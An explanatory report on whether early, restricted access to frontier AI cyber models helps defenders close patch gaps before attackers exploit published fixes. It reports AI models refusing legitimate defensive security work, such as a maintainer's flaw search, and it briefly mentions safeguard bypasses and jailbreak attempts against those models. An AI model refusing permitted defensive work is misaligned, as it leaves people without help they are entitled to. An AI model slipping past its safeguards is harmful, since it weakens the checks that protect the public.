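# Does giving defenders early access to frontier AI models protect users from attacks built on published patches?

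## Background: why a security patch can help attackers

A security patch is a change to a program that removes a vulnerability, which is a flaw that lets someone make the software do what its owner does not allow. A patch protects every device that installs it, but anyone can examine the patch to learn where the flaw was and then attack devices that have not installed it. Attackers have exploited the delay between a patch's release and its installation for decades, and AI models that read and write code well have made this much easier.

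Since April 2026, AI developers have offered their most capable models for security work to selected defenders first, and to the public later or with limits. This practice, called staged release, aims to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs one such programme, Project Glasswing. However, a fix made in the code sometimes takes months to reach people's devices, and the value of the head start depends on what happens in between.

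### From discovery to the last unpatched device

A flaw in curl, a free program and library that a very large number of devices use to transfer data over the internet, is a zero-day as long as no fix is available. A researcher who finds the flaw will usually write a proof of concept, which is code that triggers it without giving control, for example by crashing the program. An exploit uses the flaw to gain access or control. Most researchers report the flaw privately to the maintainer and publish it after an agreed period, a practice called coordinated disclosure.

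Stenberg (2025), the lead developer of curl, describes in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* what happens to such a report. A team of seven maintainers usually first responds within an hour, then takes hours to several days to work out whether the problem is real. Most reports do not describe a security flaw. For those that do, the team and the finder agree on a severity rating and write a first patch, which normally waits for the next scheduled release, at most 56 days away. About a week before the release, the team warns the people who maintain open-source operating systems so they can prepare their own updates. On release day, the team ships the fix and publishes an advisory that identifies the affected versions, the mistake, and the exact change that fixed it.

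The flaw is now an N-day: its fix or description is public, but it remains open on devices that nobody has updated.

Larger vendors have more steps to complete. Silvanovich (2026) lists six in *How to fix a bug in a fix*, written for Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown flaws in widely used software. They are triage of the report, patch development, testing, review by partners such as mobile carriers, delivery, and activation, which often means a restart. In an emergency, delays usually come from testing and delivery rather than triage or development. A faulty update can stop a phone from working or even from receiving the next update, so vendors tend to send patches to a few users first and watch for problems. Many devices also check for updates only at set intervals, and users put off installing them.

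Security researchers often summarise the spread of a patch by its half-life, the time it takes for half of the vulnerable devices to get it. The other half can take far longer. Industrial control systems and medical devices often have fixed maintenance windows or firmware that only the manufacturer can change, and some equipment never receives a patch.

### How attackers learn from a patch

Someone looking for an unknown flaw in a browser or an operating system has millions of lines of code to search. A patch narrows the search to the few places the developers changed. Attackers can compare the software before and after the patch to find the flaw it fixed, a technique called patch diffing. For example, if the new version checks the length of an input and the old one did not, the old version probably mishandled inputs that were too long. Attackers still have to turn that knowledge into an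 exploit, find targets and avoid detection.

Comparing the versions before and after a patch is easy with open-source software, because the source code and its history of changes are public. Developers may also add a test that reproduces the original problem, to make sure it does not return. The comparison is harder with closed-source software, because a company such as Microsoft ships only compiled programs, and an attacker has to reconstruct readable code from them. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) explains that the reconstructed code lacks the variable names and much of the structure that help a reader follow the original. But Microsoft has to ship the changed program to deliver a fix, so attackers can obtain both versions, together with a short public advisory for each flaw.

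The difficulty of turning a patch into an exploit long protected users, because few people could do it and it often took them weeks. That protection has weakened. In laboratory tests, Xiao and colleagues had a restricted Anthropic model build working exploits from Firefox and Windows patches within hours. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, now treats a delay of zero between patch and exploit as a reasonable, if imperfect, model of how attackers behave. This is an assumption for planning, and many patches will never attract an attacker, but vendors can no longer count on a few weeks without attacks after publishing a fix.

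### The two parts of the patch gap

The patch gap is the time from when a fix becomes public until a device has it. Silvanovich measures it from the release of the fix, while Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), an account of security work on the Chrome browser, applies the term to fixes that are visible in public code but have not reached users. The full gap includes both the wait for release and the wait for installation.

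The wait for release mostly affects open-source software, where developers often work on a fix in public before any user can install it. The median wait was 19 days for the 18 Firefox patches that Xiao and colleagues studied. A change to Chrome's main code typically takes weeks to reach the version most people run. Google therefore moves some security fixes straight into the current release, depending on their severity, and is testing two security releases a week.

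The curl project long handled this wait in two ways. It published fixes for serious flaws only about 48 hours before a release, and couldn't wait longer because its testing systems run on public code. It published fixes for low- and medium-severity flaws earlier, without mentioning security. Nearly all fixes took this second route, since only two of about eighty confirmed flaws over roughly five years were rated above medium. This worked only if nobody recognised them as security fixes. The project has since stopped trying to keep these lesser flaws private, because a flood of reports had exhausted the maintainers. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that researchers must report them publicly from 26 October 2026.

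The quiet period can be short, as the maintainer of cohttp, a web library for the programming language OCaml, found. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) describes receiving a private report of a flaw found with an Anthropic model and opening the proposed fix to public review. About ten minutes later, his own web server was receiving probes for the same kind of flaw. The fix went public on 14 August 2026, according to *Zehn Minuten vom Patch zum Angriff* (Cornelißen, 2026), and Madhavapeddy released the corrected version on 22 August, so attackers could read the fix for eight days before users could get it in a release. The logs of one server are not enough to prove that the probes came from someone who had read the fix, since automated scanners try common flaws around the clock.

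The same case shows that some defenders are outside the early-access programmes. Before publishing the fix, Madhavapeddy asked Anthropic's model to look for related flaws. It refused because he did not have vetted access, which lets organisations or people the developer has checked use a model with fewer cyber safeguards. Another developer's model carried out the search.

The wait for installation affects all software. For closed-source products it makes up nearly the whole gap, because the fix usually becomes public on the day it ships. Chrome downloads updates silently but has to restart before they take effect. Google says that triage, fixing, testing and release take one to two days, and that waiting for the user to restart can add significantly to the risk. Organisations often delay updates on purpose. Xiao and colleagues report that Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages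 updates for businesses, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of enrolled devices and forces a restart only on day 11.

A vendor can shorten the wait for release on its own, but the wait for installation also depends on users, administrators and equipment suppliers. Vendors can sometimes protect users before a patch is installed. Silvanovich describes remote switches that let a company turn off a vulnerable feature without users installing anything, as Apple did in 2019 when a flaw in Group FaceTime let callers eavesdrop. This works only for features that the vendor has built to be switched off and that users can do without for a while.

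### WannaCry: 59 days with a patch available

WannaCry is the best-known attack on computers whose users were slow to install a patch. Microsoft published the patch on 14 March 2017 and rated the flaw critical, according to btw.media's *NHS England and WannaCry*. On 12 May, 59 days later, WannaCry began locking computers and demanding payment. It affected more than 200,000 machines in at least 100 countries.

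The damage is best documented in England's National Health Service. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that the attack disrupted at least 80 of 236 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. It infected 34 of them, along with 595 general practices. NHS England estimated that more than 19,000 appointments were cancelled. The damage could have been worse had a researcher not activated a "kill-switch" in the malware that evening.

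Defenders had several options during those 59 days. Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so installing the March patch would have protected them. NHS Digital, the service's technology body, had asked trusts to do this on 17 March and again on 28 April. About 5% of NHS computers and equipment still ran Windows XP, for which Microsoft no longer issued patches. Trusts could have isolated these machines from the network, although staff might have had to do some tasks by hand. Managing their internet-facing firewalls would also have guarded trusts against infection, even without the patch.

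The Department of Health did not know which trusts had followed the alerts, because it had no formal way to check. Some scanners ran Windows XP, and only their suppliers could update them. By the evening of 14 May, two days into a national emergency, only 44% of general practices had applied the necessary patches.

WannaCry provides evidence about slow patching but little about patch diffing. Its creators didn't need to study Microsoft's fix, because an exploit developed by the US National Security Agency had leaked online in April 2017. The exploit's origin made no difference to the hospitals, whose machines were still vulnerable to it.

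### How long finders wait before publishing

Disclosure periods are supposed to give vendors and users time to act. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the usual convention, in which finders publish a flaw 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. In practice, the 90 days often start when the finder reports the flaw to the vendor, as in Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* and the *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of Trail of Bits, a security research firm that waits 30 days after a patch before publishing.

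The deadline puts pressure on the vendor to produce a fix. The wait after the patch gives users time to install the update before a full technical account appears. In November 2026 two organisations that report flaws shortened these periods, but they disagreed about the wait after the patch.

| Policy | Time before the finder publishes | Further wait after a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 days | 30 days |
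| Project Zero, since 13 November 2026 | 90 days; 60 from February 2027; 30 from January 2028 | None beyond the deadline |
| Trail of Bits | 90 days | 30 days |
| Anthropic, flaws reported before 2027 | 90 days | 45 days |
| Anthropic, flaws reported from 1 January 2027 | 30 days if high or critical; 45 days otherwise | 30 days before full technical details |

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives two reasons for the shorter deadline. Models can now help write fixes, and when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Anthropic says it is seeing more of these rediscoveries but gives no figure. If Anthropic is right, attackers could find a flaw themselves while it is kept secret for 90 days.

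Project Zero accepts this argument but is moving gradually. Vendors had warned Silvanovich that a sudden cut would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers, and that developers might rush to fix flaws that have a deadline before worse ones that don't. Silvanovich argues that the wait after a patch no longer means much, because attackers can work out the details from the patch almost at once, and that it gives users a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic still waits 30 days. Withholding a write-up probably does little to stop an attacker with a strong model, but it may slow down those who would otherwise copy a published method.

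### What early access has to achieve

Defenders are finding and fixing more flaws. Microsoft's monthly Windows update fixed 570 vulnerabilities in July 2026, about 620 in August and about 972 in September. *Microsoft's Patching* (Schneier, 2026) presents this as a good example of AI helping defenders more than attackers. That seems right for the code itself, but each fix also starts its own patch gap, and having more updates to install does not make people install them faster. Fixes are also falling behind discoveries. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of them (Anthropic, 2026).

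The risk to users depends on their exposure, the time their devices spend unpatched while a working exploit exists. Exposure depends partly on how quickly users install updates and partly on the time to exploit, which is the number of days from a patch or disclosure to the first known attack. This number is negative if the attack came first. Exposure also depends on whether attackers would have found the flaw anyway. If they would have found it within weeks, fixing it early spares users an attack for which no patch exists. But if nobody would have found it for years, publishing the patch can put users at risk sooner than they otherwise would have been.

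To protect users, early access therefore has to speed up discovery and repair, and the fixes must also reach devices before attackers get comparable tools. Attackers could get those tools from a public release or from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run and whose developer cannot later withdraw access. Does the head start shorten the time that users stay open to attack?

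## How the restricted releases of 2026 were arranged

Whether a head start helps users depends partly on who gets it and how long it lasts. Three developers made restricted releases in 2026. Anthropic kept its model from the public for nine weeks. OpenAI released most of its models widely and loosened the safeguards for users it had vetted. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave security partners access to a model two weeks before its planned public release for download.

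### Anthropic: from 50 partners to open applications

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to the partners in Project Glasswing and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic named eleven launch partners besides itself, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to scan their own code and open-source code. Anthropic covered the first stage with up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

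On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to roughly 200. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), many came from sectors that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet security requirements before getting the model. Anthropic looked for organisations whose code many others rely on, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

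A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for risky requests. When a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Claude Mythos 5 lacks the cyber safeguards, and only Glasswing partners could use it for security work.

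Until 9 June, outsiders could not use a model of this class. Since then, anyone with a paid account has been able to use one, and only its safeguards prevent attackers from using its hacking capabilities. On 2 June Anthropic had written that no developer it knew of had safeguards strong enough for such a release. By 9 June it judged its own ready. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and had not found one, though the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

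The release lasted three days. On 12 June the US government applied export controls to both models after learning that Amazon researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including the defenders in Glasswing. Anthropic argues in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass unlocked only routine defensive work, which weaker public models could also do.

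Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government gave its approval on 26 June. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for its other partners, including those abroad. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a stricter classifier. A defender who relies on a restricted model can therefore lose it suddenly, for reasons unrelated to the defender's conduct.

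Anthropic next gave more people access to the model's results, but not to the model itself. From 21 August, business customers could scan their code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security, a product that returns a list of flaws and suggested fixes for a person to review. Anthropic also began working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their tools. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic argues that the riskiest users are those who can steer the model directly, and that someone who receives only a patch or an alert can do much less harm.

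On 6 October Anthropic opened applications for Mythos models through its Cyber Verification Program, which had previously loosened safeguards only on less capable models. The programme now has three tiers, and Glasswing members move to the most permissive one, Specialized Access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives the terms:

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | User limit | Target time for a decision |
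|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

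Applicants verify their identity, describe their security work and confirm that they have controls such as multi-factor authentication. Anthropic reviews each application for Specialized Access together with the US government. Approval normally covers only an organisation's own systems and independent research, so a security firm needs separate permission to use the model for clients.

In a test of 50 cybersecurity tasks, the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 blocked 46 for users with Defense Access and none for users with Red Team Access, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did with no safeguards. Users outside the programme could not get past the first prompt on any task. Most applicants will therefore get help with confirming and fixing flaws, but little with the kind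 of attack work this test measures.

The same tiers apply to the newest version, Claude Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with the public Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices starting at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of Mythos Preview's. By default, Anthropic keeps users' data for 30 days to look for misuse.

### OpenAI: graded access for many defenders

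On 5 February, two months before Glasswing, OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, a pilot that let verified users do security work with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, with fewer interruptions. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that the company started the pilot because a request to find vulnerabilities in some code might come from its developer or from someone planning an attack, and safeguards that block the attacker also hinder the developer. Knowing who made the request helps to tell the two apart.

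A week after the Glasswing launch, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its public GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests and can analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI first gave access to a limited number of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it also announced it was expanding the wider programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

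By 7 May, OpenAI offered three levels of access. The public had GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, and verified defenders had the same model with fewer refusals. A smaller group responsible for critical infrastructure had a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber. In *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), OpenAI says it trained the preview mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. The full version, which OpenAI released to trusted defenders in June, was also more capable. It turned known flaws into working exploits in 39.5% of tasks on the ExploitGym benchmark, compared with 25.95% for GPT-5.5.

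OpenAI now runs these efforts under the name Daybreak. *Daybreak* (2026) describes an expansion on 22 June that let security companies put GPT-5.5 into their products, so that their customers could benefit from the model without using it directly. OpenAI also founded Patch the Planet with Trail of Bits, which pays security researchers to work with open-source maintainers. The researchers check each finding and fix before it reaches the maintainers, who are already struggling with many poor reports. More than 30 projects signed up, including curl.

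On 10 August OpenAI divided Daybreak into two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the system that screens security requests to OpenAI's general models, but the models still refuse some requests. Daybreak Red offers specialised models, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber. Approved individuals and organisations could apply for either tier, and from 1 September individuals had to protect their accounts with hardware security keys.

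OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models completed advanced requests in a test, such as developing a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of them. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 2% with Blue access and 1.5% with no special access. OpenAI and Anthropic used different tests, but both found that the tier that was easiest to join allowed little of the most sensitive work. OpenAI's broad access mainly covers everyday defence, such as reviewing code, investigating incidents and checking patches.

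OpenAI took more precautions with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it has rated Critical for cybersecurity under its own safety framework. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws and develop exploits against many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen the safeguards, according to *Path to Astra*. On 3 September it gave Astra to a limited set of Daybreak organisations, with paying customers to follow "in the coming days", as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A head start of a few days is too short for most patches to reach users. OpenAI also planned to keep Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers after the general release, so the head start would continue for those capabilities.

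### Z.ai: a two-week delay before an irreversible release

In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model trained to find vulnerabilities through practice in controlled environments. The company said it would hold back the model's parameters for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. During that time, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

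A delay like this gives a developer much less control than vetted access. Customers of Anthropic and OpenAI use the models through accounts, so the developers can watch for misuse and close accounts. They can also add a classifier, as Anthropic did within weeks of the Amazon report. Z.ai cannot do any of this for a copy of GLM-5.3 running on someone else's computer, and it has acknowledged that it will not be able to control how people modify or use the model.

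The delay therefore protects users mainly through the fixes that reach their devices within those two weeks. Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, not counting the time users take to install the update. Projects such as curl may also hold a fix until their next scheduled release. Partners who spent the two weeks scanning their code might have found many more flaws, but they could have protected users from only some of them by the end.

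### Narrow or broad access

Anthropic gave two main reasons for starting with a small group. The first was that nobody yet had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse. The second was that a flaw in the most widely used software puts billions of people at risk, so the maintainers of that software should have the model first. Anthropic expected the group to grow. In June it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, and that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

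OpenAI objected to choosing defenders one by one, writing in April that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It proposed granting access by objective criteria, such as identity checks, that it could automate over time. It also said that attackers were already experimenting with existing models, so defenders who waited for access were losing time. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Briefing Governments on Cybersecurity Capabilities*, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said the company's approach would let more organisations, such as local water utilities, use advanced tools.

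Much of this disagreement is about how well a developer can tell defenders from attackers. An identity check can't establish what someone will do with the model, and an attacker might steal any new account. Hardware keys and monitoring reduce these risks, but neither company has published figures on how often vetted users misuse their access, so it is hard to say how much risk broad access adds. Keeping the group small is also risky, because attackers can find flaws in software whose maintainers never got the model.

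The two programmes have since become more alike. Both now have a tier that individuals can join, a stricter tier for exploit work, and products that deliver results without giving users direct access to the model. One remaining difference is that Anthropic accepts only organisations for exploit work.

Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon, two researchers on AI and cybersecurity, think this debate leaves out the harder problem. In *Beyond Glasswing* (2026), an article for the legal and security publication Lawfare, they agree that restricted access gives defenders time but list its drawbacks: it delays the benefits of new models, makes developers' claims harder to check and divides organisations into those with access and those without. Their main criticism is that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a concrete plan for turning access into protection where it was needed most. Hospitals, utilities and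 port authorities often run old systems that they cannot easily interrupt. They also compete for security staff with employers that pay more, so they may have access to a model but nobody to supervise it.

Ee and Kraprayoon compare restricted access to a pandemic lockdown. China controlled Covid-19 for about two years, but its vaccines were weaker than Western mRNA vaccines and too few elderly people took them, so many people died when the restrictions ended. To avoid wasting defenders' head start from restricted access in the same way, Ee and Kraprayoon want a government-backed programme that would first decide which defenders need help most urgently, then turn general models into tools that work in a hospital or a water plant, and send engineers to organisations that cannot hire their own. They cite as an example a US government project that is spending more than $40 million on automated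 tools to find and patch flaws in hospitals, with simulated hospitals for testing.

WannaCry supports their argument, because NHS trusts already had the patch but had not installed it, and a better tool for finding flaws would not have changed that. However, the comparison with a pandemic may understate what early access can do by itself. If a large vendor fixes a flaw and its product updates automatically, many users are protected without any expertise of their own.

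Since the article appeared in June, both developers have taken steps that partly address it. Anthropic's August plan to build Mythos 5 into existing security products resembles one of Ee and Kraprayoon's suggestions, to start with companies that already protect many customers. Anthropic calls its plan the fastest way to reach the teams that defend hospitals and utilities. It also created a fund of $35 million in credits for work on open-source security.

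On 3 September, OpenAI committed $1 billion over six months to subsidised access, training and technical support. OpenAI is giving priority to water and power operators, state and local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), it says access is useful only to people with the training and support to use it. So it is running a pilot that combines access with hands-on help, in partnership with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supports thousands of US public bodies. Daybreak already had about 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces.

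None of the $1 billion is cash, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* points out. A utility can use the credits to find weaknesses and the training to understand them, but it still has to pay for the staff and downtime needed to install fixes.

### Defenders without the model

During the first months, many defenders had no access, or had access that did not cover their work. Glasswing's first members were mostly large US companies. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders still faced high refusal rates from the leading models. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after the guardrails on US models hindered its work. GLM-5.2 was useful because it is an open-weight model, so Hugging Face needed nobody's approval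 to use it.

Some of these gaps have narrowed. Madhavapeddy, the cohttp maintainer whom Anthropic's model refused to help, could now apply for Defense Access as an individual and expect an answer in about two days. Organisations that need Red Team Access wait longer because demand is high.

Wider access to the models helps the people who install patches less than the people who write them. Anthropic chose many Glasswing partners because of the software they maintain. These partners can find a flaw and publish a fix, but administrators at thousands of other organisations then have to test and install it, and most of them have never used the model. Cloud companies are an exception, because they can update the machines they run for their customers.

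In May, Anthropic urged developers to release fixes sooner, make updates easier to install and press users still running vulnerable versions to update. It urged network defenders to test and install patches faster, and to use protections that do not depend on any one patch, such as multi-factor authentication and detailed logs. Developers in Glasswing had a powerful new model to help them follow this advice, while most administrators had only the public models.

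Giving every administrator the restricted model would not remove the delay either, because only the supplier can update some equipment. The model could still help a hospital work out which machines to isolate, if the hospital has staff who can isolate them without interrupting patients' care.

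## Theory: how patch speed and exploit speed determine exposure

The same head start can protect one group of users almost completely and leave another badly exposed. The model below illustrates why, using round numbers and assuming that devices install patches more regularly than they really do.

### The exposure formula

Let U(t) be the share of vulnerable devices that still lack a fix t days after its release. If the half-life stays at h days, then U(t) = 2^(−t/h). With a half-life of 10 days, for example, 50% of these devices are still unpatched after 10 days, 25% after 20 days and 12.5% after 30 days.

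Let T be the day on which attackers first have a working exploit. Exposure, E, is the area under U(t) from day T onwards:

E = (h / ln 2) × 2^(−T/h) days

The term ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. The first factor, h / ln 2, is the average time a device waits for the patch. The second is the share of devices still unpatched when the exploit arrives. The result is an average over all devices, including those that installed the patch in time. An average exposure of three days across a million devices means three million device-days on which an attack could succeed.

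### Four cases

| Half-life (h) | Exploit exists from (T) | Exposure per device |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Day 30 | 0.0001 days |
| 2 days | Day 0 | 2.9 days |
| 30 days | Day 30 | 21.6 days |
| 30 days | Day 0 | 43.3 days |

A 30-day delay is close to the time skilled people used to need to build an exploit. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study, Ablon and Bogart (2017) found that a group of professional exploit developers took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit for a flaw they had found. The day-0 rows match Project Zero's current planning assumption.

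Slowing attackers by 30 days removes almost all of the fast updaters' exposure, because 15 half-lives pass before the exploit is ready and only about one device in 33,000 is still unpatched. For the slow updaters, only one half-life passes, so the delay halves their exposure. It saves them more days than it saves the fast updaters (21.6 compared with 2.9), but they still have about three weeks of exposure.

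The protection a delay provides depends on how many half-lives it lasts. Cutting exposure by 90% takes about 3.3 half-lives, which is a week for the fast group and 100 days for the slow one. A restricted release that lasts a few weeks can give the fast group nearly all the time it needs, but not the slow group.

Slow updaters can gain as much from patching faster as from a 30-day delay in the exploit. If their half-life falls from 30 days to 15, their exposure to an immediate exploit falls from 43.3 days to 21.6. If the exploit takes 30 days, the faster patching cuts their exposure from 21.6 days to 5.4.

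The formula counts exposure from the release, so it leaves out any time when the fix is visible in public code but users cannot install it. For the Firefox patches mentioned earlier, the median wait was 19 days. If an attacker builds an exploit on the first day of a wait that long, they can use it against every device for 19 days before the release, and a fast updater's exposure rises from 2.9 days to 21.9. An attack that begins before any fix exists also adds one day of exposure for each day until the release.

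### Devices that never get the patch

Some devices never receive a fix, and for them the area under the curve has no end. The calculation then needs a cut-off, such as one year. If 5% of devices stay unpatched for good, about the share of NHS equipment that ran Windows XP at the time of WannaCry, the average exposure over the first year becomes:

| Half-life of the other 95% | Exploit exists from | Exposure per device in the first year |
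|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Day 30 | 16.8 days |
| 2 days | Day 0 | 21.0 days |
| 30 days | Day 30 | 37.3 days |
| 30 days | Day 0 | 59.4 days |

The fast group has lost most of its advantage. With a 30-day delay, the 5% account for nearly all of its exposure, and each further day of delay spares them only one day of exposure. Isolating or replacing these devices would reduce exposure more. An average half-life can hide a milder form of the same problem. If 90% of devices have a half-life of two days and the rest have one of 30 days, the slow 10% account for nearly all the exposure after a month.

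Exposure also differs from harm because the formula counts every unpatched day equally, while attackers prefer valuable targets and may lose interest in an old flaw. *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (Rescorla, 2004) describes how attacks usually start slowly, increase as ready-made tools spread, and then decline. People also patch faster once they hear of attacks, as they did during the Code Red worm. The half-life can then shorten after an exploit appears, which would make the day-0 figures somewhat too high.

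### A head start and a larger flow of fixes

Restricting a model delays attackers only if they need a model that strong to build the exploit. In that case, T is the time left in the head start when the fix comes out. If the restriction lasts nine weeks, users have 63 days to install a fix released on the first day and none to install one released on the last.

If fixes come out evenly over the nine weeks and attackers build exploits as soon as they get the model, average exposure per fix falls from 43.3 to 22.8 days for slow updaters and from 2.9 to 0.1 days for fast updaters. A two-week restriction, like the one Z.ai announced, lowers these averages only to 37.0 and 0.6 days.

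These figures are for a single fix, and early access also produces more fixes. Total exposure is roughly the exposure per fix, multiplied by the number of fixes and by the share of them that attackers turn into exploits. If the number of fixes doubles and that share stays the same, slow updaters need an extra 30 days of delay to keep their total exposure from rising, while fast updaters need an extra two days.

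Microsoft's monthly count of fixes rose by a factor of 1.7 between July and September 2026. Offsetting that increase would take 23 more days of delay at a half-life of 30 days, or 1.5 more days at a half-life of two days. Early access may not have caused the whole increase, and multiplying the risk by the number of fixes overstates it when fixes arrive together. A Windows user installs one monthly update that fixes all of that month's flaws, so the exposures overlap, and a tenth exploit adds little for an attacker who already has nine. But an update with more fixes gives attackers more chances to find a flaw that is easy to exploit, which brings forward the first day the device is at risk.

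So far the calculation has counted the exposure each fix creates but not the attacks it prevents, which users would have faced if an attacker had found the flaw first.

### Rescorla's test for whether to publish

Rescorla's paper turned this comparison into a formula. When a defender finds and publishes a flaw together with its fix, users bear the cost of the attacks that follow, C_pub. When an attacker finds it first, users bear that cost later, plus the cost of the attacks made in secret before anyone notices, C_priv. If p is the probability that attackers would find the flaw on their own, publishing reduces the expected cost of attacks only when

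p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If secret attacks do as much damage as public ones, p must be above 50%. Rescorla expected secret attacks to do much less damage, because few attackers know about the flaw and word tends to leak out, by one estimate within about a month. In that case, p must be even higher.

To estimate p, Rescorla examined whether software was running out of flaws. If the pool of flaws is small, the rate of discovery should fall over time and any given flaw is likely to be found again. If the rate never falls, the pool is practically unlimited and rediscovery is rare. Using the May 2003 edition of a public vulnerability database, Rescorla found no significant decline in the discovery rate for four widely used systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. When Rescorla grouped flaws by the year they entered the code, the rate clearly declined only for those from 1999.

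Pooling all 1,391 usable flaws did show a decline, though Rescorla warned that this method exaggerates it. The fitted curve implies that a flaw has about a 22% chance of being found in a given year. Rescorla argued that even if somebody eventually finds every flaw, people prefer harm later to harm now. If next year's losses count for 3% less than this year's, an attacker's discovery would have to do 12% more harm than a defender's for publishing to be worthwhile. If they count for 12% less, it would have to do about 50% more harm.

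Rescorla concluded that the data did not show enough benefit to justify the effort of finding flaws, not that finding them was harmful. Several assumptions favoured publishing, such as treating every rediscovery as an attacker's, but one, that people find flaws in random order, counted against it. A critic on a mailing list replied that in his experience different people tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla (2004) answered that this was "certainly an open question".

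The paper also says that its result would change with faster automatic patching, which lowers C_pub and makes publishing more attractive, or with faster exploit development, which does the opposite. The exposure formula represents these two speeds by the half-life and the time T. At the time, Rescorla could still describe patch diffing of closed-source software as a persistent rumour.

### How often two people find the same flaw

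Two studies in 2017 tried to measure rediscovery directly. One, by Ablon and Bogart, used the records of a private group that had collected 207 exploits between 2002 and 2016, and treated the collection as a stand-in for a government's arsenal. They checked the collection at regular intervals, counted how many of the flaws outsiders had found and published, and removed those before the next check. The typical share was 5.7% with one-year intervals. It was 0.87% with 90-day intervals and 40% when they treated all 14 years as a single interval.

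The same data give a higher estimate when counted differently. Ablon and Bogart estimate that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average, from when the group discovers the flaw to when someone else publishes it. If the risk is constant, the chance that someone else publishes a given flaw is about 13% a year. This estimate covers only 127 of the exploits and leaves out flaws in software that nobody maintains any more, which tend never to become public.

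Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used public bug reports instead. They took 2,679 records, nearly all of high or critical severity, and counted those that at least two independent finders had reported:

| Software | Records | Reported by more than one finder |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome, 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Android, 2015–2016 | 352 | 21.9% |
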